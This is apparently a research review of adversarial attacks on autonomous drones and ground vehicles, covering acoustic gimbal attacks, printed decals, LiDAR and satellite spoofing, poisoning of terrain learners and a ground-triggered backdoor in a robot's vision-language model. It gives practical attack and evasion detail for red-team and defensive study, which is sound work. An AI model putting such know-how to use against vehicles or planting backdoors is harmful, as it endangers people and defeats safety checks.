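Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture steady. A gyroscope senses rotation, and the motors turn the camera the opposite way. Sound at certain pitches makes the vibrating part of the gyroscope resonate, which produces a false reading. The motors correct for a rotation that never happened, and the camera swings. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect to make a drone follow the wrong person.

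Trackers assume that objects move only a little between frames, so they search near the target's last position. In the simulations of one gimbal, sound could turn the camera at up to 135 degrees per second. For a camera that takes 30 frames per second:

shift per frame = 135° ÷ 30 = 4.5°

At a distance of 10 metres, this shift is about 0.8 metres. If a second person is walking one or two metres from the first, the tracker may soon find the second person where it predicts the first will be. At 60 frames per second the shift is half as large, and Li and colleagues found that the attack was less successful at the higher rate.

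The attacker in this study doesn't know the drone's tracking software but has studied an identical gimbal and can locate the drone and both people throughout. In the main version, the attacker has also attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone, for example by posing as a maintenance technician.

In simulated attacks across five trackers and two gimbals, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and either switched or lost its target in 93.6%. Without an attack, switches were rare or absent. Gusty wind made one tracker lose its target in most trials but seldom caused a switch.

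The physical trials gave similar totals of 79.1% and 95.5%, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on a bench with a stationary drone. In the other ten, a commercial drone hovered at about 5 metres with the sound source attached. Its built-in tracker switched targets in six of these flights and failed in some way in eight. Six out of ten is compatible with a true switching rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

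Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to touch the drone, because a separate speaker worked as well as an attached source in bench tests (84% against 78%). But the speaker was only about 10 centimetres from the gimbal, and they did not test it against a drone in flight. The conference's reviewers also thought it unclear whether other gimbals would respond the same way. The study is good evidence that a saboteur with access to the drone on the ground could carry out the attack, but weak evidence that an enemy could do so with a loudspeaker in a treeline.

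### Printed decals seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues studied roof decals meant to hide vehicles from a drone overhead. They tested eleven models on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles, from altitudes of about 19 to 63 metres. The attacker had white-box access to two of the models, one that labels pixels and one that detects objects.

Their most useful contribution is a control. Any large sticker may confuse a model a little, so they compared each optimised decal with an ordinary one of the same size:

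net success = success with the optimised decal − success with the ordinary decal

The optimised decals succeeded against the four object detectors in 3% to 7% of cases. Subtracting the success rate of the ordinary decal left a net success of at most 2.6 percentage points. The ordinary decal alone accounted for more than half of the success against three of the detectors and about a third against the fourth. The models that label pixels were more vulnerable, with net success from about 1 to 60 points. The model with the highest net success found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal.

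The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to see what real ink can reproduce. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than those assumed in the optimisation. They then optimised one pattern with idealised colours and another with the colours the printer could produce. Surprisingly, the printable pattern was stronger against three of the six standard pixel-labelling models, though weaker against two of the four detectors. The researchers tested two likely explanations, that duller colours helped or that fewer colours helped, but neither explained the result.

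Altitude mattered much more. The number of pixels that a decal occupies in the image sets a limit on how much of the pattern can reach the model:

pixels across the decal = width of the decal ÷ width of ground covered by one pixel

A 2-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide when each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. From twice the height, it is 18 pixels wide and covers a quarter as many pixels. Against the pixel-labelling model that the attacker had full access to, the success rate from nearly overhead fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres. The success rate also fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

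Finally, the researchers stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that reproduced the view from a drone. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, the detector found the vehicle every time, with and without the decal. For no successes in 21 independent trials, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133, or 13.3%

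The experiment can't show that the attack is weaker in reality than in simulation, because 21 failures in a row would still happen about 7% of the time if the true rate were the simulated 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues' upper limit of 13.3% may also be too low, because the photographs came from only seven independent camera positions, and the same formula gives 35% for seven trials. They warn against applying the 13.3% to full-size vehicles outdoors.

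### Why the rates change outside the computer

Woo and Lee tested patterns meant to fool an object detector, both in simulation and on a full-size car. In simulation, patterns laid around the car worked best and cut the detector's confidence by 85.5%. In the physical tests, a pattern on the roof worked best because it stayed in view more consistently. It left the detector's score at about 20% to 34% of its normal value. An attacker who relied on the simulation would therefore have put the pattern in the wrong place. Adding simulated weather to the optimisation did not reliably make the patterns more effective.

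| Study | Images or simulation | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 53.6% of frames, known trackers | Carried by hand: 7 of 7 within half a metre for the best patterns. Commercial drones in flight: 0% to 80%, depending on the drone and the goal |
| Li and colleagues | 75.0% switched, 93.6% disrupted | Bench: 81% and 97%. Flight: 60% and 80% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 12.1% | 0 of 21, upper limit 13.3% |
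| Woo and Lee | Confidence cut by 85.5%, patterns around the car | Score at 20% to 34% of normal, pattern on the roof |

The studies measure success differently, so the rows are not comparable. Within the first row, the physical result is better than the digital one, partly because the digital criteria are stricter. FlyTrap also benefits from feedback in the physical test. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up more of the pattern, which shrinks the box further. A decal on a parked vehicle does not have this advantage, since the drone may never come close enough for the decal to affect the model.

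The evidence is strongest for viewing angle and altitude among the possible causes of loss. Ink had mixed effects. The simulated decals' success varied only from 10.8% to 17.4% between times of day, which suggests that lighting matters less than geometry, but no study isolated the effect of glare. The effect of motion on printed patterns is also largely untested, because the decal images contained no motion blur and the white-box FlyTrap drone moved at walking pace.

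Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, printed their own patches and concluded that such attacks were not a major threat at the time to the overhead detection they studied, though they did not rule out that a patch could work. Like the RAND report, they pointed out that simpler methods can work better. An attacker can defeat a stop-sign detector with a clever sticker, but putting a bag over the sign is simpler. The ordinary decals in the later study support this point, and an enemy can also hide a truck from a drone with camouflage nets.

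### Defences against an attacker who knows of them

A defence may stop existing attacks and still fail against one designed to evade it. Xie and colleagues tested three defences that check a tracker's output for inconsistencies, the first two on recorded video and the third in a simulated flight.

PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box changes shape and position as a person's would. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of the original attacks, but for only 2.8% after the researchers optimised the pattern to keep the box person-shaped. VOGUES checks whether the target has a plausible human pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% for the original attacks to 52.4% for the redesigned ones. However, an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, which would make it hard to use. VisionGuard looks for abrupt movements of the drone itself. It missed the attack at every setting, even those at which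 normal tracking caused an alarm. Redesigning the attacks to evade the first two defences reduced their success rate by at most about 10 percentage points, and for some trackers the rate rose.

Sharifi and colleagues describe two other common defences. One blurs or compresses each image before the model processes it, to remove the fine detail that many attacks depend on. Xie and colleagues argue that this fails against patterns optimised over many conditions, and the decals from the September study contain little fine detail. However, neither team tested this defence. The other is adversarial training, in which developers include attacked images in the training data. Sharifi and colleagues rate it as demanding for small drones, and Xie and colleagues knew of no version for trackers that follow a single object.

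Li and colleagues mostly discuss defences against Banshee without testing them. Soundproofing the gyroscope adds weight and cost. Software could compare the gyroscope's readings with the movement visible in the images, although an attacker might falsify both. Limiting how fast the gimbal can turn did reduce the attack's success. Two of the trackers they attacked had features to make them more robust, one against camera movement and the other against similar-looking objects. Both switched to the wrong target more often than simpler trackers of the same type, because they followed the wrong person when a simpler tracker would have lost its target. The simpler tracker may be safer for a drone that stops when it loses its target.

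### Landing sites and visual navigation

Most of these experiments targeted either commercial drones that follow people or models that find vehicles in pictures. A cargo drone has to choose a route and a place to land, and there is much less direct evidence about attacks on those tasks.

Cameras have become the main sensor for precise landing without GPS, according to *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026), which lists robustness to changes in lighting and texture as an open problem. If ordinary changes in texture still cause errors, deliberate ones probably can too. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) tests an attack on landing, but it uses a backdoor in the model rather than a pattern that an enemy lays on the ground.

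*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (2026) describes software that looks for flat, level and unobstructed ground. It combines evidence from many frames so that a brief error has little effect, and rejects any area too small for the drone. The tests, in a laboratory and a simulator, dealt with sensor noise and vibration but did not include an adversary. An adversary's printed pattern would stay in place and could cause the same error in every frame, and combining the frames would then make the software more confident in that error. In the simplest calculation of this kind, if each frame doubles the estimated odds that a site is safe, ten frames multiply those odds by 2^10, or 1,024.

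For navigation, the closest evidence concerns depth, the software's estimate of how far away things are. In *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV* (2025), a drone with one inexpensive camera detected and avoided obstacles in its path only when a learned model estimated depth from the images. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes attacks on depth images as impractical in the real world because they require precise changes to very many pixels. But an attacker can instead change the scene from which the software calculates depth. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that a patch caused large depth errors in two-camera systems, in simulation and in real scenes under varied conditions. The patch was not tested on a drone. Xie and colleagues cite DoubleStar, an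 earlier attack that projects light into the paired cameras that some drones use to avoid collisions.

The mechanisms behind these attacks should carry over to supply drones better than the success rates. Banshee acts on the camera mount before any image reaches the software, so it could affect any drone whose gimbal has a similarly sensitive gyroscope, whether the drone is following a person or lining up with a landing pad. FlyTrap depends on the relation between apparent size and distance. A drone that judges its height from the apparent size of a landing marker uses the same relation, and would overestimate its height if the software measured only part of the marker. Neither attack would transfer as directly to a ground vehicle that measures distance by laser.

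The decal results may also be more worrying for a landing drone than for one that flies past. A landing drone looks almost straight down and descends through the heights at which the simulated decal's success rose from 3.6% to 69.1%. The decal hid a vehicle from the model, and a drone that overlooks a vehicle could try to land on it. None of these studies combined the real drone, full-size obstacle and complete landing software needed to test this.

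## Experiments on laser ranging and positioning

A ground vehicle that measures distance by laser avoids some of the attacks that mislead a camera. But it often uses the same measurements to work out where it is, especially without a satellite signal, so false measurements can corrupt both its position estimate and its picture of the surroundings. In experiments with small test platforms, researchers have caused position errors of several metres.

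### How scan matching finds a position

A LiDAR usually produces 10 to 20 scans a second. In scan matching, the software shifts and turns each new cloud of points to find its best fit with a map, which gives the vehicle's position and heading. Some vehicles use a map made in advance. Others match each scan to the ones just before it, which gives only the movement since the last scan, so small errors add up.

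The usual measure of fit is least squares. The software looks for the position and heading T that

minimise Σ eᵢ(T)²

where eᵢ is the distance between point i, after the software has moved it by T, and the nearest point or surface in the map. The software starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it:

correction = −H⁻¹b, with H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ and b = Σ Jᵢᵀeᵢ

Jᵢ is how much point i's error changes with a small movement in each direction. H adds up these effects over all the points, so it measures how well the scan determines the position in each direction.

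Suppose a vehicle is standing on a forest track, with ten laser points on the long banks to its left and right and two on a tree trunk ahead. The banks look the same from anywhere along the track, so they fix only the sideways position. The forward position depends on the two points on the trunk. An attacker now adds two false points on a surface that seems to have come one metre closer since the last scan. The software assumes that the surroundings are still, so it attributes the change to the vehicle's own movement. Least squares averages the evidence:

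forward error = (2 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5 m

If the two false points had seemed to move sideways, they would have competed with ten genuine ones:

sideways error = (10 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 = 0.17 m

The same forgery causes three times as much error in the direction with fewer genuine points. If the attacker repeats it over ten scans, the forward error grows to 5 metres in about a second.

Real software uses thousands of points and ignores any that have no counterpart within a set distance. It therefore rejects a false surface that jumps too far between scans, but not one that moves in small steps.

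### SLAMSpoof

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a roadside laser to attack LiDAR positioning. The laser can inject false points, such as those of a wall that isn't there, or replace real points with noise. It affects only about 80 degrees of the LiDAR's view, so the team scored each place on a route by how much scan matching there depends on points within one such sector. Open areas scored as more vulnerable than places with buildings on all sides, where enough genuine points remain outside the sector.

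The score predicted positioning errors well in simulation. With one positioning algorithm, a false wall caused an average error of 0.6 metres in the safest places and 16.7 metres in the most vulnerable. A device placed at random caused an error of about 1 metre on average, compared with 11 to 14 metres for one placed using the team's method. The attacker therefore has to survey the route first, which is easier if supply vehicles use it regularly. The vehicle's owner can calculate the same score, and Nagata and colleagues suggest using it to decide where a vehicle needs more sensors.

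In the outdoor test, a ground vehicle relied only on LiDAR for positioning. The removal attack caused errors of 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres in three algorithms, and the injection attack caused errors of 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres. The paper's headline figure of at least 4.2 metres therefore applies only to removal. Injection had been stronger in simulation, but the real equipment could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. The team had limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres so that vulnerability would vary along the course, which may have excluded distant landmarks that would have helped with positioning.

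To see what such an error could mean, take a vehicle 1.5 metres wide, centred on a track that engineers have cleared of mines to a width of 4 metres:

room on each side = (4 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 m

If the software estimates the vehicle's position 4.2 metres too far left and steers to correct this, the vehicle ends up 4.2 metres too far right. Its nearer side is then 1.45 metres beyond the edge of the track. Even the smallest error in the outdoor test, 2.8 metres, would take the whole vehicle off the cleared ground.

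This assumes that the error is sideways and that the vehicle steers by its estimated position. The first assumption is reasonable because the team measured the distance from each false position to the nearest point on the normal path. But the figures show where the software placed the vehicle, not where a self-steering vehicle would have gone. A vehicle that follows stored coordinates is the most exposed to this error. One that plans around obstacles in a local map, as X-Racer does, would still detect a bank or ditch beside it, but not the edge of a cleared lane with no visible boundary.

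### D-SLAMSpoof and a defence with inertial sensors

Buildings offered less protection against the attack in Nagata, Koide and colleagues' *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) than against the earlier one. The false surface is flat or has a corner, so its points push the position estimate in a consistent direction, whereas those on the earlier attack's curved wall partly cancelled one another out. The surface also moves in steps small enough for the software to accept, so the error builds up from scan to scan.

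The team simulated both attacks on recorded drives around a campus, from 100 attacker positions on each of three courses. They counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of 3 metres or more. Across three algorithms, the new attack succeeded in 87.2% of cases and the old one in 22.8%. Two of the algorithms already combined the laser data with data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

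The physical test used a sensor rig indoors instead of a complete vehicle. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three algorithms, but this rate comes from running the software 100 times on each recording with different random starting values. It shows that the result did not depend on chance in the software, but does not show that 100 separate attacks would have succeeded.

The same paper proposes a defence that compares the movement estimated by laser with the movement estimated by inertial or wheel sensors:

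discrepancy = w₁ × difference in direction + w₂ × difference in speed

When the discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the vehicle discards the laser position and navigates by the other sensors. It restarts laser positioning when the attack ends. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were genuine, and the defence detected 97% of the errors the attack caused.

The 96% would fall if attacks were rare. If half of the test data came from periods under attack, the defence must have raised false alarms on about 4% of the normal data. At that rate, on a route where an attack is in progress only 0.1% of the time, about 98% of alarms would be false.

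A false alarm matters because inertial positioning gets worse quickly. If an accelerometer has a constant error, or bias, the position error grows with the square of time:

position error = ½ × bias × time²

A bias of 0.05 metres per second squared would use up a vehicle's 1.25 metres of room in about seven seconds. Wheel sensors slow this drift on firm ground, but wheels slip in mud. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weights w₁ and w₂ are hard to set for an unfamiliar course, and tested the defence only in simulation. The design is promising, but an army would need to know its false-alarm rate on rough ground before relying on it.

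### MirrorDrift

Some newer LiDARs mark their pulses and reject any that they did not send, which makes injection much harder. A mirror avoids this protection because it returns the LiDAR's own pulses. As Yahia, Alla and colleagues explain in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), the LiDAR assumes that each pulse travelled in a straight line:

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

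If a mirror is 3 metres away and reflects a tree 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR records a tree 8 metres away, in the direction of the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by reflecting the pulses away from it. When the team tested mirrors on an experimental vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, false obstacles triggered emergency braking. This is stronger evidence of danger than a corrupted scan alone, because the error passed through the whole driving system.

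In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a moving mirror to attack positioning. In 20 simulated runs for each of three algorithms, the average errors were 2.3 to 3.3 metres. A mirror in a random position caused errors of about half a metre, and without a mirror the errors were 0.1 to 0.2 metres. Blocking part of the view had little effect, so false reflections caused most of the error.

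For the outdoor test, the researchers mounted a LiDAR with built-in interference protection on an electric wheelchair. They moved the mirror by hand because wind made their motorised mount unstable. The errors were 6.03, 3.46 and 4.77 metres. The last two came from algorithms that already used inertial data, so adding an inertial sensor did not prevent the attack. Those algorithms combine inertial and laser data and keep relying on the laser data, whereas the defence in *D-SLAMSpoof* can discard it.

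Choosing the mirror's position had little advantage over placing it at random when the mirror was more than 3 metres from the vehicle's path. An enemy who can get that close to a supply track could also lay a mine. A mirror would make more sense for an enemy who wants to capture the load intact or conceal the cause of the failure.

| Attack | Physical test | Sensors used for positioning | Result |
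|---|---|---|---|
| SLAMSpoof | Outdoors, ground vehicle | LiDAR only | Removal: 4.2 to 8.4 m. Injection: 2.8 to 4.8 m |
| D-SLAMSpoof | Indoors, sensor rig | LiDAR, with inertial data in two of three algorithms | Error of 3 m or more in nearly 100% of software runs |
| MirrorDrift | Outdoors, electric wheelchair | Protected LiDAR, with inertial data in two of three algorithms | 3.5 to 6.0 m |

The papers do not give the driving speeds or the number of separate physical runs, so the physical errors demonstrate that the attacks can work but cannot be used to estimate how often they would. Speed could matter a great deal, because a faster vehicle leaves less time for the error to build up. The laser device in SLAMSpoof can follow a target up to 50 metres away, so a vehicle passing close by is within range for about 100 metres. At 2 metres per second, the vehicle covers this distance in 50 seconds,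 or 500 scans at ten a second. At 10 metres per second, it takes 10 seconds, or 100 scans.

### How object detectors fare

Vehicles also use laser points to recognise objects. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine object detectors on 195 recorded road drives from Waymo, the robotaxi company, with simulated attacks added to the recordings. An injection attack succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle at the false location, and a removal attack succeeded if the detector missed a real vehicle.

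Injection succeeded in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the detector and the attack, and removal succeeded in 50% to 100%. The removal rates are high partly because of the test's design. Detectors missed 68% to 100% of the targets when the simulated attack erased at least 97% of the points in the chosen sector, and 50% to 77% when it erased 90%. The rates also cover only the scans in which the simulated device fired successfully, so an attacker in the field would do worse.

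Detectors that performed better on normal data tended to resist removal attacks better but were easier to fool with false objects. The detector with the lowest score on normal data accepted 32% of the false vehicles in the hardest injection test, compared with 54% for one of the best. Zhang's team suspects the cause is a common training method in which developers paste copies of objects into other scenes to give the model more examples. This resembles an injection attack and may teach the model to accept objects that do not fit their surroundings. An army that chose its detector only by accuracy on normal data might therefore end up with vehicles that are more likely to stop for false obstacles.

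Detectors that combined several scans recovered quickly once an attack stopped. One that used four scans missed about 90% of its targets when all four were under attack. It missed only about 15% as soon as the newest scan was clean, even though the other three were still corrupt. An attacker therefore has to keep the attack going to hide an obstacle from such a detector.

For an off-road vehicle, models that label every laser point may matter more than models that find cars. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, describe a toolkit that developers can use to stress-test both kinds before deployment. It scores a labelling model by the overlap between predicted and true areas:

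overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either

On road data, an attack that used only the model's outputs cut the average score from 64.7% to 19.5%. A white-box attack, which used full knowledge of the model and was limited to changes of the same size, cut it only to 38.3%. An attacker with full knowledge could also run the first attack, so the white-box attack was not the strongest possible. A blue team that tested only against it would have overestimated the model's robustness. Both attacks altered the data digitally, so a real attacker would need access to the vehicle's data path or a physical way to produce the same changes.

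### Satellite jamming and spoofing

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals:

measured distance = speed of light × (arrival time − sending time)

The receiver has an imprecise clock, so it needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the clock error. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so shifting the apparent arrival time of one signal by 14 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 4.2 metres.

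Satellite positioning signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A jammer overpowers them with noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofer transmits imitations with altered timing, so the receiver continues to report a position, but a false one. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate but can still be jammed. Jamming also makes a vehicle depend more on scan matching, which a mirror or laser can corrupt.

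Many vehicles blend the satellite position with a prediction from their other sensors, and give more weight to whichever is more certain. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on self-driving road vehicles, describe a Kalman filter as a common way to do this. In one dimension:

weight of the satellite position = P ÷ (P + R)

where P is the variance (squared uncertainty) of the prediction and R is the variance of the satellite position. Suppose a false satellite position is 4.2 metres from the prediction and R is 1 square metre. Among buildings, scan matching works well and P might be 0.25. If the filter rejects differences of more than three standard deviations, the limit is 3 × √1.25 = 3.4 metres, so it rejects the false position. In an open field with little to match, P might be 4. The limit is then 3 × √5 = 6.7 metres, so the filter accepts the false position, gives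 it a weight of 0.8 and moves its estimate by 3.4 metres. Open ground can therefore make a vehicle easier to deceive by satellite as well as by laser.

Cross-checks with other sensors make deception harder. Inertial sensors do not depend on outside radio or light, although the sound attack on drone camera mounts shows that attackers can disturb a gyroscope. Inertial sensors can reveal a sudden jump in position, but not a shift slower than their own drift.

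A camera can estimate movement by following details from one picture to the next. This method works poorly in darkness and thick dust, and Khan and colleagues list two attacks on it, one with printed patterns and one with laser light. Radar works in fog and rain and measures speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency, so it can expose a false speed. But its picture is coarser, and researchers have falsified both objects and speeds in radar data.

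### Whether combining sensors solves the problem

Researchers who defeat one sensor often recommend sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a defence. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and checked how much evidence supports this advice. Only 7 of the studies attacked a system that combined sensors, and only 15 included real-world tests. Many papers proposed fusion without showing that it would stop the attack they had just demonstrated.

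Some attacks on combined systems needed to deceive only one sensor. In a 2020 study, for example, Shen and colleagues used false satellite signals against a positioning system that also had other sensors. In ATLAS, the detector that combined a camera with LiDAR accepted 37% of the false vehicles in the hardest injection test, even though the camera images showed no vehicle there. It also missed at least 68% of the vehicles that the attack had removed from the laser data, although they were still visible to the camera.

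Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on both sensors by adding a false pedestrian to a camera image and the matching laser scan. The detector detected the false pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is weak evidence about fusion because the laser forgery alone might have been enough. Khan and colleagues describe the detector as a fusion version of PointPillars, which normally uses only laser points, and they report no test with just one of the two forgeries. A physical attacker would also have to align the forgeries in space and time from a position with a clear view of the vehicle.

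A second sensor protects a vehicle only if the software detects disagreements between the sensors and responds safely. If a camera shows open track and the LiDAR shows a wall, the software must decide which reading to act on. If it brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop the vehicle by deceiving one of them. If it brakes only when both do, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by deceiving either one. Slowing down and asking the operator is safer, but an attacker can exploit that too, and a casualty on board may not survive the delay. A red team should therefore test the rule for resolving disagreements as well as each sensor.

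### From roads and campuses to forest, mud and dust

The AUKUS partners (Australia, Britain and the United States) included laser and GPS attacks in a military trial, but the experiments above took place on roads, on campuses, in laboratories or in simulation. False pulses and mirrors work by the same physics in a forest, though their success rates would probably be different there.

Tree trunks on all sides should help scan matching as buildings do, because they provide many points to match, but moving foliage makes the matches less reliable. Fields, deserts and snow have few landmarks and are probably closer to the open areas where SLAMSpoof worked best. Airborne dust can reflect laser pulses, and mud on the sensor can block them. These effects resemble weak injection and removal attacks, so a defence that looks for these anomalies may raise more false alarms. Mud and dust could also interfere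 with an attacker's laser or dirty the mirror. None of the laser studies measured these effects.

Off-road vehicles sometimes lose track of their position even when no one is attacking them. Jia and colleagues ran three trials of their navigation method on a course with a fallen log. One failed because the position estimate diverged after a wheel struck a tree trunk. A cross-check would have to distinguish such a jolt from an attack, or respond safely to both. On another course, a competing method failed to detect rocks under leaves and drove into a dead end, which suggests that an enemy could sometimes hide an obstacle under leaves.

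Test data is also scarcer off road. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists three earlier datasets with about 300, 7,500 and 13,000 frames, none of them recorded in extreme weather. Researchers who add simulated attacks to these recordings cannot learn how the attacks would work in a snowstorm.

The closest published attack on off-road perception targets camera images. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, Deoli, Vierling and colleagues (2024) combined 1,442 images of forests and trails and trained two networks to label the terrain. They then made small digital changes to the images, with full knowledge of the networks. Both networks had an overlap score of 0.69 on normal images, but on attacked images one scored 0.39 and the other 0.58. The normal and attacked scores come from different sets of images, so the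 attack may not account for the whole difference. Training on attacked images helped, but a network trained on one form of the attack still did badly against another.

That experiment changed terrain labels, which are only one input to a traversability estimate. A search of research preprints found no attack on an off-road traversability model itself, though unpublished or classified tests may exist. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of autonomous navigation by robots and software agents, describes research on attacks against these systems as relatively limited.

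The road experiments cannot show how newer traversability models would respond to attack. The system that Triest and colleagues published in October 2026 learns without human labels, partly by predicting missing parts of its map and partly by inferring terrain costs from examples of driving. Filling in missing terrain might help a vehicle withstand a removal attack, but it might also replace a hidden ditch with smooth ground. A red team could test for this by removing the laser points from a real ditch and checking whether the planned route crosses it.

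## Experiments and disclosures on training data, models and software

An error in a corrupted model persists wherever the vehicle drives, whereas a misleading pattern or laser pulse works only while it is in front of the sensor. Many off-road vehicles learn from ground they have just crossed, which gives an adversary an unusual opportunity to introduce such errors.

### How a vehicle learns from its own driving

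Engineers often retrain off-road software because no set of recordings covers every kind of ground. Labelling images by hand is expensive, and *FLINT* (2026) notes that the definition of passable ground is ambiguous. A model trained in one place often fails in another. If engineers then retrain it on the new terrain, it may lose what it learned about the old. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem catastrophic forgetting.

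Self-supervised learning avoids hand labels by taking them from the vehicle's own experience. In *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* by Bu, Sun and colleagues (2025), the software labels ground as safe wherever the wheels have touched it, and as impassable where the laser has clearly detected an obstacle. During a drive, it also keeps a list of prototypes, which are numerical summaries of the kinds of ground it has crossed. If a new sample z is less than 0.9 similar to every prototype, it becomes a new prototype. Otherwise the software adjusts the closest prototype v:

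new v = 0.99 × v + 0.01 × z

The software rates the ground ahead as safer the more it resembles a prototype. Bu and colleagues trained a model on spring and summer recordings and tested it on autumn and winter ones. Updating the prototypes cut the share of impassable ground that the model rated passable from 34.5% to 19.4%.

Other methods learn from how rough the ride is. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024), a project with US Army Research Laboratory funding, recorded vibration, suspension movement, the ground's appearance and the vehicle's speed. The all-terrain vehicle at first overestimated the difficulty of driving on grass, but after a few seconds on it could tell smooth vegetation from rough. Over five laps, the safety driver intervened 3 times at the more cautious setting, compared with 23 times for a method that used only terrain shape.

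Triest and colleagues use human driving as the example, assuming that an expert's route is close to the best one available. Training compares this route with the planner's own choice, then lowers the cost of ground that only the expert used and raises the cost of ground that only the planner would have used.

### How an enemy could teach a false lesson

No published experiment appears to have poisoned any of these terrain learners, so the following risks are inferences from how the methods work.

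The software can learn a false rule from a correctly labelled sample. For example, an enemy could lay branches over firm ground, which a vehicle then crosses safely. The prototype method needs only one unfamiliar sample to add this surface to its list of safe ones. If the enemy later hides a ditch under similar branches, the software may rate it as safe. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the vehicle always stays on passable ground, but that assumption holds during the first crossing and does not prevent this error.

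A method that learns from little data can also go wrong on little data. Suppose the software has 20 samples of smooth grass with a roughness of 0.2, and slows down on grass once the average reaches 0.4. An enemy digs hidden bumps with a roughness of 0.8. The number of rough samples k needed to slow the vehicle is given by:

(20 × 0.2 + k × 0.8) ÷ (20 + k) = 0.4, so k = 10

With 2,000 smooth samples, the enemy would need 1,000 rough ones, though SALON's actual calculation also weighs similarity and uncertainty, so the real numbers would differ. SALON performed about as well as methods trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data, which is an advantage in unfamiliar country but may make it easier to mislead. Fast learning also helps the vehicle recover once it drives on smooth grass again. However, when SALON's memory is full, it discards samples of the most common kinds of ground to make room for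 rarer ones, so a false lesson about a rare surface could last longer.

Learning from expert drivers has a different weakness, because the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. If enemy fire or false mine warnings keep drivers off a good track, the model may learn to avoid similar ground.

Sharing labels between vehicles could spread such errors. *FLINT* gives an example that involves no attacker, in which a robot that can crush a bush labels it as passable, which misleads a smaller robot that can't. An intruder with access to stored recordings, one of the eight points of interference in Bastian's diagram, could change the labels without altering the terrain.

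One possible safeguard is to test each update before the vehicle uses it. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that tests updates on recent and older data held out from training. This should catch an update that worsens performance on familiar ground. But if an enemy has altered the recent ground, the recent test data will be misleading in the same way as the training data, and the update will score well on it. An army would also need test recordings from ground that the enemy could not reach.

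### Backdoors in learned models

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored control policy as one that behaves like a clean policy on normal inputs but switches to the attacker's chosen behaviour when a trigger is present. The attacker may not need to break into anything because, as *PNAct* (2025) explains, a user who outsources training or downloads a finished model may receive the backdoor with it.

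*StepTrigger* by Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) is the most relevant experiment for rough terrain, and it uses the ground as the attack's trigger. A simulated four-legged robot chose its destinations with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The researchers trained the model to send the robot towards a blue cylinder, representing a person, after it had walked over a dense patch of small stones. The robot detected the patch through the pressure on its feet, so the attack needed no suspicious text or visible marker.

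Stumbles and collisions also produce unusual pressure, so the researchers included many such events in the training data and paired them with harmless behaviour. Only 124 of the 2,686 original samples contained the real trigger, although the researchers repeated these until they made up about 30% of the training set. They then tested 240 further samples:

| Situation | Model chose the person as its target |
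|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1 of 80 |
| Misleading pressure, such as a collision | 6 of 80 |
| Stone patch | 61 of 80 |

The 76% figure is for single decisions. A robot makes several while it crosses the patch, so the chance of setting off the backdoor during a crossing could be higher. In some simulated walks the robot turned towards the cylinder, but the researchers did not measure how often it got there or test any defences. In a wheeled vehicle that learns from vibration, an attacker could use the vibration data as a trigger in place of data from a robot's feet.

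Repeated decisions also make the backdoor easier to notice. If the model chose the person in 1 of every 80 normal decisions, the chance of at least one such choice in 100 decisions would be:

1 − (79/80)^100 = 0.72

A long test might therefore expose this backdoor, if the testers recognised the choice as suspicious. But one event in 80 is too few for a reliable estimate, and testers might never detect a better-made backdoor this way.

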